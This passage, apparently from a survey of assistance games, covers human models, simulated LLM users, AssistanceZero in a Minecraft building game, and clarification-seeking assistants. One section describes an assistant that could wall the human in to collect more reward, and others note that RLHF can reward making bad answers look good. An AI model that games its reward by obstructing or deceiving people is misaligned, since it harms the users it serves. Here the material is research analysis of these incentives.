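The cause was the assumed cost function. Javdani and colleagues had noticed that people slow down near an object to line up the hand, so they made the cost fall as the hand approached the object. This shifted the robot's belief toward whichever object was nearest, even if the hand was only passing by. The robot became confident in the wrong goal, and its movement canceled out the person's gentle input. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed this part of the cost function, the robot reached the right bottle in both examples they examined.

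Some of the failures also occurred on a real robot arm. A person could always free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have to "fight" the robot to get there. Blending combined the person's and the robot's movements, so if they steered around opposite sides of an obstacle, the arm could go straight into it.

Later systems use both ideas. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses Q_MDP for an assistant that infers goals from spoken or written instructions as well as actions. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) averages the movements suited to each goal, weighted by the belief, then blends the result with the person's command. Averaging movements differs from averaging their values, as Q_MDP does. If the best route is to the left of a post for one goal and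 to the right for another, the average movement can lead into the post. Q_MDP would give that movement a poor score under both goals.

All these systems need a list of goals to average over. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that shared-control systems usually consider only goals plausible in the current scene. The systems also need a model of how people steer toward each goal. Javdani's thesis replaces the assumption that people ignore the assistance with a model learned from how they behave while receiving it. The new model changes the robot's policy, which can change people's behavior again, so the thesis alternates between learning the model and updating the policy.

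## Where the model of the human comes from

A designer who has never seen the user can still model them by assuming that people act sensibly. The designer can then use recordings of people to correct or replace this assumption.

### Starting from near-rationality

The simplest way to learn a person's policy is to count their actions. The assistant stores the actions from each episode along with the goal the person turned out to have. It then estimates π_H(a | s, θ) as the share of times the person took action a in state s when they had goal θ. These shares converge to the true probabilities, but slowly, because each of the door grid's 735 combinations of state and goal has its own counts, and counts from one cell don't help estimate the probabilities in the next.

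Fern and colleagues therefore start from a guess. They solve the task without an assistant, turn the Q-values into a Boltzmann policy, and treat that policy as if it summarized α₀ earlier observations. (Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior.) If the person then takes action a on n(a) of N occasions, the updated estimate is

π_new(a | s, θ) = (α₀ π_Boltzmann(a | s, θ) + n(a)) / (α₀ + N)

For example, suppose the food lies two cells east and two cells north, and no door is open. The east and north doors each have a Q-value of −4, and the other two each have −5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann policy opens the east and north doors with probability 0.37 each, and the south and west doors with probability 0.13 each. The assistant then sees the person head for food from this cell six times, and they open the east door every time.

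| Strength of the prior, α₀ | East | North | South and west (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counts only) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

With counts alone, the assistant would rule out food if the person ever opened the north door first. With α₀ = 10, it has learned the person's habit of going east, but a trip north would still be compatible with food. Fern and colleagues note that several actions are often optimal, and that the updated model will come to reflect any systematic preference a person has among them.

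In Fern and colleagues' test with students, the Q_MDP assistant kept the Boltzmann policy throughout and still saved about half the actions. The door grid suits this assumption because the shortest route is obvious. Fern and colleagues had in mind tasks that are easy to understand but tedious, such as clicking through folders. The assumption also requires the designer to compute Q-values for every goal, which is impossible in a building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

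### Copying recorded behavior

Behavior cloning is supervised learning applied to human actions. A neural network receives the state and the goal and outputs a probability for each action. Training raises the probability it gives to the actions people took. Unlike a table of counts, the network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

For their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building 18 houses. Each person saw the goal as a transparent blueprint. In nine episodes the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could communicate only by watching each other.

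The usual measure of prediction is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. The best cloned model scored 1.89 on people building alone, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the action the person took, out of more than 20,000 possible actions. Because there were so few recordings, the researchers took precautions such as randomly swapping block types in the training data, so that the network couldn't memorize that a certain wall was made of brick. Without this step, the score rose to 2.41.

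Even a model that predicts single actions well can perform badly over a whole task. A wrong action leads to a situation that no person in the recordings was in, where the next prediction is less reliable. If each action has a 1% chance of leading somewhere unfamiliar, the chance of this happening within 100 actions is about 63%. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that models trained to imitate people play chess, Go and the board game Diplomacy worse than those people do.

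### Combining imitation with planning

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a remedy called piKL. It plans for reward but incurs a penalty for straying from the cloned policy. The resulting policy π maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_clone)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice with known Q-values, the solution is

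π(a) ∝ π_clone(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

If the cloned policy is uniform, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, it combines people's habits with their interest in the goal. A cloned model of the person in the door grid might learn that they prefer the east door but give too much probability to the two useless doors.

| Model, with λ = 0.5 and β = 2 | East | North | South and west (each) |
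|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Boltzmann | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| piKL | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The piKL model keeps the seven-to-one preference for east over north, which planning alone could not have predicted, and nearly eliminates the useless doors.

People differ in skill, and λ can represent this, since a smaller λ gives a stronger player. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) draws λ from a probability distribution to imitate players of different skill levels, then trains an artificial partner as a best response to this mixture of players.

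### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two by trial and error purely for reward, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates a Boltzmann-rational builder. They trained three more by behavior cloning, one on recordings of people building alone, one on recordings of people building with a helper, and one on both. They then built a piKL model on each of the three clones. The last two columns give the average share of the house that a model or person had finished when building alone.

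| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | Finished after 5 minutes | Finished after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Cloned, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Cloned, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Cloned, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
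| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 95% |

The models trained for reward finished almost the whole house in the time people took to build less than half, but they predicted human actions very poorly. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, and the PPO model did worse than that. A builder can place the blocks of a house in a huge number of orders, and training only for reward does not favor the order a person would choose.

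The cloned models predicted people best but built too slowly. The piKL models were slightly less accurate but built at close to human speed, partly because they were tuned. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, a search parameter plays the role of λ, and they chose its value with both accuracy and speed in mind. The model finished 60% of the house in five minutes at a lower setting and 36% at a higher one.

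An assistant might learn to exploit the quirks of the model it trains with. To check this, Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and paired each assistant with every other model for 100 episodes. In most pairings, the modeled human completed at least as much of the house as when building alone, with fewer actions. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, even though another model was better at predicting single actions. Those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst.

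The comparison gives an advantage to models based on recordings, because six of the eight test partners came from the same 18 episodes. It is still good evidence against assuming rationality in this game. The researchers used the piKL model built from all the recordings for the assistant they later tested with people.

### Recording people with and without a helper

People act differently when they have help. They may leave the digging to a helper, or break a block the helper misplaced. A human model trained only on data from people building alone has no examples of anyone correcting a helper's mistake, so an assistant trained with that model may not learn what a correction means.

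In the Minecraft data, each model cloned from one kind of episode predicted that kind better than the other, but the differences were small (0.04 and 0.07). The model cloned from all 18 episodes predicted both kinds better than either specialized model did, so with this little data, having twice as many recordings mattered more than having the right kind.

A recording with a helper shows only how people respond to that particular helper. The experienced Minecraft player, for example, made few of the mistakes that a half-trained assistant makes, so those recordings show little about how people respond to such mistakes. Javdani's method of alternating between collecting data and updating the robot's policy addresses this, but each round needs new recordings.

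### Inferring a person's biases

All the models so far describe either a typical person or an individual whose behavior the assistant has already seen. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, Sebastiaan De Peuter and Samuel Kaski consider an assistant that helps a new person with a new problem. The assistant has to infer the person's biases as well as their goal while giving advice.

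In their model, the person first picks an action a, with Boltzmann noise. They then consider the advised action a′ and switch to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ (Q(a′) − Q(a))))

If the two actions look equally good, the person switches half the time. The Q-values describe the problem as the person sees it, which may be a distorted version of the real one. The distortion depends on hidden bias parameters, and the assistant keeps a joint belief over these and the reward.

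One task is to plan a day trip, choosing from 100 sights. About half of the simulated travelers have an anchoring bias, meaning they refuse to consider adding any sight more than 500 meters from their current route.

Suppose half of all travelers like museums and, independently, half are anchored. A traveler who considers a museum accepts it with probability 0.9 if they like museums and 0.1 if they don't. The assistant suggests a distant museum, which the traveler rejects, and then a nearby one, which they accept.

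| Belief that the traveler likes museums | Assistant that ignores anchoring | Assistant that infers it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After they reject the distant museum | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| After they accept the nearby museum | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The first assistant treats the two answers as contradictory evidence about museums. The second concludes that the traveler likes museums and is 85% likely to be anchored. It can then suggest more museums near the route. An assistant that plans ahead may also suggest the nearby museum to learn from the traveler's reply.

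De Peuter and Kaski ran the day-trip task 75 times. From 18 interactions onward, travelers with an advising assistant had significantly better trips than with any of the alternatives, such as a system that observes the traveler for a while and then plans the rest itself. They also tested one assistant that assumed every traveler was anchored and another that assumed none was. After 11 interactions, both did significantly worse than the assistant that inferred the bias.

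In a second task, a simulated manager decides how much of each of three products to make and systematically over- or underestimates demand. The average reward was 123.7 without help and 185.5 with advice. A system that knew the true reward and made every decision itself earned 187.6. Again, assistants that assumed a particular bias did worse than the one that inferred it.

These simulated people followed the same type of model that the assistant used to interpret them, and their biases were always among those it considered. The experiments show that an assistant can tell a known bias from a preference, but they did not test how it would handle a bias that nobody had thought of. Even when the assistant considers the right biases, the evidence can be ambiguous, since a traveler who never adds distant sights may be anchored or may just dislike walking. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result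 by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is not always possible to identify both biases and rewards from behavior.

### Language models as simulated users

For assistants that work through conversation, the human's actions are messages. A designer can give a language model a task description that the assistant can't see and have the model write the user's messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the environment's transition function, which is the role of a fixed human model in an assistance POMDP.

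Designers commonly make such a simulated user by prompting a general-purpose model to play the part, which requires no human data, or by fine-tuning a model on messages that real users wrote. These messages often come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. The people played the same customers and talked to the same agent. The paper scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on style, information sharing, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, and agreement on how often the agent succeeded and how good it was. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other,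 and the best simulated user scored 76.0.

The simulated customers were too polite, wrote too much and gave too many details. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. These habits made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded in up to 77.8% of tasks with simulated users, compared with 63.6% with people. Asking one model to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

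Simulated customers may also lack options that real ones have. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in τ-bench the simulated user can't give up the goal. Training with such a user doesn't teach an assistant that people lose interest.

The models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored lower still in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, at 46.9 to 67.2, and had trouble following the detailed instructions. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the strengths of both types. They fine-tuned a model on WildChat, then rewarded it for covering the whole task and for writing messages that a second network classified as real. They retrained the second network every 25 steps, because otherwise the simulated user soon learned a narrow set of tricks for getting its messages classified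 as real.

A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, met basic quality standards and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| Source of the user's messages | Valid conversations |
|---|---|
| Real users | 80.2% |
| UserLM-2.0 (Gul and colleagues' model) | 46.2% |
| Best earlier fine-tuned model | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 6.7% |

For tasks with seven parts, the rate for UserLM-2.0 fell to 13%, compared with 82% for real users. People and prompted models differ partly in when they reveal information. Real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while two prompted models that Gul and colleagues examined revealed 70–77%. An assistant trained with these models gets less practice working with incomplete requests.

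Language models can be misleading judges of how realistic a simulated user is. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.85 and reference dialogues 0.77, largely because it gave higher scores to longer conversations with more follow-up questions. When Gul and colleagues used a language model to judge naturalness during training, the simulated user was easier to detect than one they trained with no reward for naturalness.

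### How simulated users react to the assistant

An assistant learns from how people react to what it does, so a human model has to give the right probability to each reaction, not just produce messages that look human. Gul and colleagues gave the detectors in their study only the user's messages, and they trained and tested their simulated user with just one assistant.

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested reactions directly by having language models write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. The table shows how often that message disputed or doubted what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

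| User | After the assistant disagreed | After the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Luna pushed back equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant agreed with a false claim that was supposed to be Luna's own, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. Most of the other models distinguished agreement from disagreement about as well as people did, but Sol and Opus pushed back far too often overall.

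Because of these differences, an objection from Luna is strong evidence that the assistant has made a factual error, while an objection from a real user is more likely to mean that the user and the assistant disagree. An assistant that learned from Luna could therefore draw the wrong conclusion when a real user sends the same message.

The results depend on language models to classify the messages and judge which claims were true, and Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations. But the differences between simulated users are large enough that a designer can't assume a recent model will react like a person.

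### Training assistants with simulated users

Suh and colleagues measured how the simulated user affects the finished assistant. They trained copies of the same small model, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing, and at each turn chose between two assistants' replies.

People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is not a detectable difference. They preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%.

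The researchers also paired each assistant with simulated users it had not been trained with, as in the Minecraft test. Automated judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

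The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user, but the other tests show that one of them learned much less that carried over. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer-service tasks, where early in training each of two agents did better with the simulated user it had trained with. That result came from single training runs.

Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned model did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a more capable model writes more fluently but not more like real users, and that fine-tuning lets it use the extra capacity to imitate them.

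Different tasks may explain why Suh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the low scores of fine-tuned models in Zhou and colleagues' study. A τ-bench customer has to convey exact details such as order numbers, while someone drafting a blog post can change direction freely. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, too, the fine-tuned user helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics and coding.

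The fine-tuned user also shares a limitation with the Minecraft recordings, because its training data came from people talking to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The last row of the table is encouraging, because that simulated user came from conversations with other assistants in a later period. But an assistant changes as it trains, and Suh and colleagues warn that the simulated user has to remain realistic throughout. They suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and keeping them short, or retraining the simulated user as the assistant changes.

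## Solving the problem with very many goals

Even with a good model of the human, the assistant has to plan. The methods described so far keep a probability for every possible goal, and Q_MDP also solves a separate MDP for each one. This works for three objects in a door grid or 226 folders, but not for a house made of blocks, because with ten types of block, even 400 positions allow 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

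A shorter list would not solve the problem. A designer could list a few thousand houses that people have built before, but the next person's house would probably not be among them, and the assistant would then have ruled out the true goal from the start.

### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game to study assistance at this scale. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing one of ten block types (air counts as a type). The state also includes the players' positions and what they are carrying. At every step, the human and the assistant can each do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. There are more than 20,000 actions because placing each type of block at each position counts as a separate action, but most are impossible at any given moment because players have a limited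 reach.

The hidden goal θ is a blueprint of a house. The blueprints come from an earlier study in which people built whatever house they liked, and the houses used for testing never appear in training. The edit distance d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the blueprint. The shared reward is the reduction in this distance:

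R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

Adding a block that belongs in the house earns a reward of 1, and breaking it loses 1. Some help requires little knowledge of the goal. For example, almost every house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging once the human has marked the outline. Placing decorations requires much more specific information.

### Why PPO learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. A PPO assistant plays many episodes and becomes more likely to choose actions that led to more reward than expected. It does not simulate possible futures before it acts. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. To train a PPO assistant, the researchers hid the blueprint and paired the assistant with a fixed human model trained to imitate recorded human behavior.

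The table shows averages over 1,000 episodes with new houses. The third, fourth and fifth rows each add a change to the row above.

| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training signal for correct block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
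| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues attribute PPO's failure to noisy rewards. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs at a certain position. Placing it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, but each attempt earns either 1 or −1. PPO would need about a hundred attempts in the same situation to tell this average from zero, even if nothing else affected the reward. In the game, the reward also depends on everything the human does, over as many as 1,500 time steps.

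Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing and breaking blocks usually lowers them, so the assistant learns to build little or nothing. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, PPO has to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from the same noisy signal.

Training the best version of PPO to also predict the blueprint reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO has no planning step that could use these predictions.

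### The danger of rewarding only the assistant's own actions

Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed or broke itself was one of the changes that helped PPO. This removes the noise that comes from the human's actions, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". The assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

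For example, suppose a house needs 100 more blocks, and the human would normally place 60 of them. An assistant that earns reward only for its own blocks would get 40. If it first walled the human in with 10 blocks, it could place all 100 itself and then remove the wall. It would lose 10 by building the wall and regain 10 by removing it, so it would earn 100 in total. Under the shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by trapping the human, because the human's blocks count too, and the house would take longer to finish.

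The PPO assistants built too little for such a strategy to matter. But the example shows why a higher score for the assistant does not always mean better help. AssistanceZero receives the shared reward.

### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many possible continuations. It can do this because the rules determine the result of every move and who wins. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero predicts the human's actions and the reward.

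A single recurrent network, meaning one with a memory, reads the history h of states and actions. It has four outputs, called heads:

- **Policy head.** A probability for each action the assistant could take, used to guide the search.
- **Value head.** An estimate of the total future reward.
- **Goal head.** A probability for each block type at each position in the blueprint.
- **Human action head.** A probability for each action the human might take next.

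The goal head makes the huge number of goals manageable because it needs only 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities to describe its belief about all possible houses. However, it loses information about how the blocks depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the goal head gives each material a probability of one half at every wall position, just as it would if a coin flip decided each block separately.

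The loss does limited harm because the immediate reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that position. Also, once the human places a brick, the network takes the longer history as input and can raise the probability of brick for all the walls at once.

During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each assistant action. Each simulation works as follows:

1. At history h, choose the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average return found so far, π is the policy head's probability, N(h) is the number of times the search has chosen an action at h, N(h, a) is how often it chose a, and c controls how much it explores.
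2. Draw a human action from the human action head.
3. Use the rules of the game to work out the next state, and add it and the two actions to the history.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
5. Continue from the new history until reaching one that the search has not visited before. Use the value head to estimate the reward from there on, then update the Q-values along the path.

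The more often the search has chosen an action from the current history, the more likely the assistant is to take it.

In step 4, AssistanceZero evaluates the human's action using the belief after seeing it, and the assistant's action using the belief before it. The human knows the blueprint, so their actions are evidence about it. Suppose the goal head gives a 10% probability to a block at some position, and the simulated human then places one there. The placement is evidence that the block belongs there, but it would look like a mistake under the old belief. The assistant's action reveals nothing new about the blueprint, so the old belief is enough to evaluate it.

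Because simulated human actions change the belief, the search can value waiting for more evidence without Q_MDP's excessive optimism.

### Training the network

AssistanceZero alternates between playing episodes with the fixed human model and training the network on the results. The blueprint is hidden from the network's input, but the training program knows it and can use it to correct the goal head. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is a weighted sum of five terms:

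| Loss term | What it trains the network to do |
|---|---|
| KL(search policy ‖ policy head) | Choose the actions that the search chose |
| (value head − actual return)² | Predict the discounted reward from here to the end |
| −log p(θ ∣ h) | Give a high probability to the true blueprint |
| KL(current goal prediction ‖ earlier goal prediction) | Avoid changing its goal predictions too abruptly |
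| −log p(a_H ∣ h) | Give a high probability to what the human did next |

The goal term replaces an explicit use of Bayes' rule. The same early moves can lead to many different blueprints, so the network does best on average by giving each possibility its correct probability. The fourth term counters the goal head's tendency to fit the most recent houses too closely. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%. Without memory, the assistant made no useful contribution, as one would expect if the right action depends on the history.

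### Better results with the same human model

With AssistanceZero, the modeled human took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair finished about 80% of the house instead of 71%. AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million time steps, compared with 5 million for PPO. But Laidlaw and colleagues tried more than 20 versions of PPO, and none built more than 7.2% of the house, so the extra training is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

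The search was useful mainly for training the policy. When the researchers turned off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action, the assistant still built 27.3% of the house, so extra computation at the time of use does not explain the result either.

They also compared assistance games with two common ways of training AI assistants. For the first, they had the cloned human model build 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict its actions without seeing the blueprints. This assistant acted when it was confident about what the human would do next, much like a program that completes code. For the second, they fine-tuned the same network to imitate an experienced player helping someone build. The piKL model played the human in this test.

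| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers tested 540 combinations of settings for fine-tuning, but the demonstrations came from only nine episodes. The comparison shows how much an assistant can learn from simulated practice when recordings of good assistants are scarce. Developers of language models use far more data, so the result does not show that assistance games would beat fine-tuning in general. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They thought people would find it hard to judge a single action, such as moving left instead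 of up.

### Building with people

Sixteen people then tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who could not see the blueprint. The order varied to balance out practice effects, and participants did not know which assistant they had.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The improvement therefore carried over from simulated to real humans, although the expert was still clearly better.

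Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this response. The human knew the blueprint, so breaking one block was evidence about the height of the whole wall, and the network had learned to use it.

The game makes some things easier than they are in everyday work. The goal is always a house, it never changes, and the reward function measures progress toward it exactly.

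### Hidden tasks in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed using the same approach to train chat assistants. Messages would replace building actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would simulate the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the assistant can't see.

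Such an assistant would have a reason to ask questions, because the first message might not describe the whole task. It would also gain less from deceiving the user. Under RLHF, an assistant can earn a high rating by making a bad answer look good. This assistant's reward would depend on the hidden task, so fooling the user would help only if it also fooled the judge.

Researchers have since built systems of this kind. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask people about pictures they want. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. After asking its questions, the assistant wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward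 was the share of the removed details that the description included.

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small language model with downloadable weights. It held 32 separate conversations for each request, and training made it more likely to repeat the choices it had made in conversations that scored above the average for that request. Every version of the model could guess some details without asking, but those guesses raised all 32 scores about equally, so they had little effect on training.

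After training, the assistant recovered 78.2% of the missing details, up from 27.7%, while asking the same number of questions. When it could not ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so almost all the improvement came from asking better questions and using the answers.

This assistant learned without a search or a separate model of its goal, even though PPO had failed in Minecraft. Its conversations had at most 15 questions, compared with up to 1,500 time steps in Minecraft, and the model had already learned a great deal about language and pictures. Comparing conversations about the same request also removes the noise from some requests being harder than others.

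M R and colleagues then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with the help of the trained and untrained assistants. Each assistant kept asking questions until the person chose to stop.

| Average per picture | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

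People got better results with fewer questions, although the questions and answers were longer. The gains in similarity were small on a scale where 1 means identical, and they may not match how satisfied people felt, because another neural network computed the scores. People could also see the target photograph throughout, whereas someone with only a vague idea of the image they want might not know the answer to a detailed question.

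The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask simulated users, it asked too few, and its recovery rate fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is not surprising, because it never chose the number of questions during training.

Suh and colleagues also gave the judge a description of the user's intent that the assistant could not see. Their best assistant, trained with the largest fine-tuned user, beat its untrained version 75% of the time on WildBench, a test made from real chatbot conversations. An assistant trained with a smaller fine-tuned user won 68% of the time, and its answers became clearer and more specific.

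In one version of the training in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the reward is the simulated user's rating of each of the assistant's replies, instead of being based on a hidden task. All the trained assistants improved on the original model, but rewarding the user's opinion brings back the incentive to look helpful that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to remove.

Models without this kind of training often start work before they know what the user wants. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on shopping, professional work and computer tasks. A simulated user began with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy", and revealed more during the conversation. When a model decided to start work, they checked whether it ranked the true task first among 15 candidates.

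The models succeeded 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in computer tasks, while people in the assistant's role reached 48%. GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns, whatever the type of task. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved a smaller model, but not to the human level. The models dated from early 2026 and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may understate what current models can do. They still show that carrying out a task and finding out what the task is are different abilities.

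### Goals that change during a conversation

In all these systems, the task is fixed before the conversation starts. But someone planning a cake might first ask for ingredients, then decide on vanilla for 12 people, and later remember that one guest can't eat dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) defines an Open-Universe Assistance Game to cover such cases. The game replaces the single hidden goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change at every step. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied.

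Under this definition, an assistant that can influence which goals the person adopts could increase its reward by encouraging many easy ones. In an assistance game with a fixed goal, the assistant has no such incentive.

Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, uses a language model to keep a short list of possible goal sets, written in ordinary language, instead of training an assistant to maximize this reward. After each exchange, the model proposes new sets, removes those that no longer fit, and compares the rest in pairs to estimate which are most likely. Another call to a language model then chooses what to do or ask.

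In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, when the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking the model to pick the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When the model had to propose the candidates itself, each method was right only about a third of the time. The main difficulty was proposing the right goal, the same problem as a list that leaves out the person's house.

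In each of simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants without goal tracking, but GOOD used more computation. Language models simulated the users and scored most of the results. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method finds an optimal policy. The method's practical advantage is that a person can read the list of goals and see what the assistant believes.

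*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without inferring the person's goals or needing a list of possible ones. The assistant learns to do the predictable parts of the work, so that the person's own choices have as much effect as possible. However, this training gives it no direct reason to find out what the person wants when the next step is hard to predict. The experiments covered only competitive programming problems.

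### Do assistance games fit deep learning?

Before AssistanceZero, Rohin Shah had explained why assistance games no longer seemed the best research direction, despite being a good description of how AI should behave. One practical reason was that they require probability distributions over very complicated goals, and Shah did not expect good techniques for this to arrive before very capable AI did.

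Shah's other reason concerns how deep learning works. Training searches for a program that does well on the training examples, and that program then makes the decisions. The program would have to remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from their behavior to provide the safety benefits of an assistance game. But training only tests what the program does on the examples. Many different programs could do well on them, including some that would behave quite differently in a new situation.

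Another alignment researcher, Alex Turner, considered assistance games mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. Shah did not go that far. He pointed out that researchers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, as he and his colleagues had done on a small scale.

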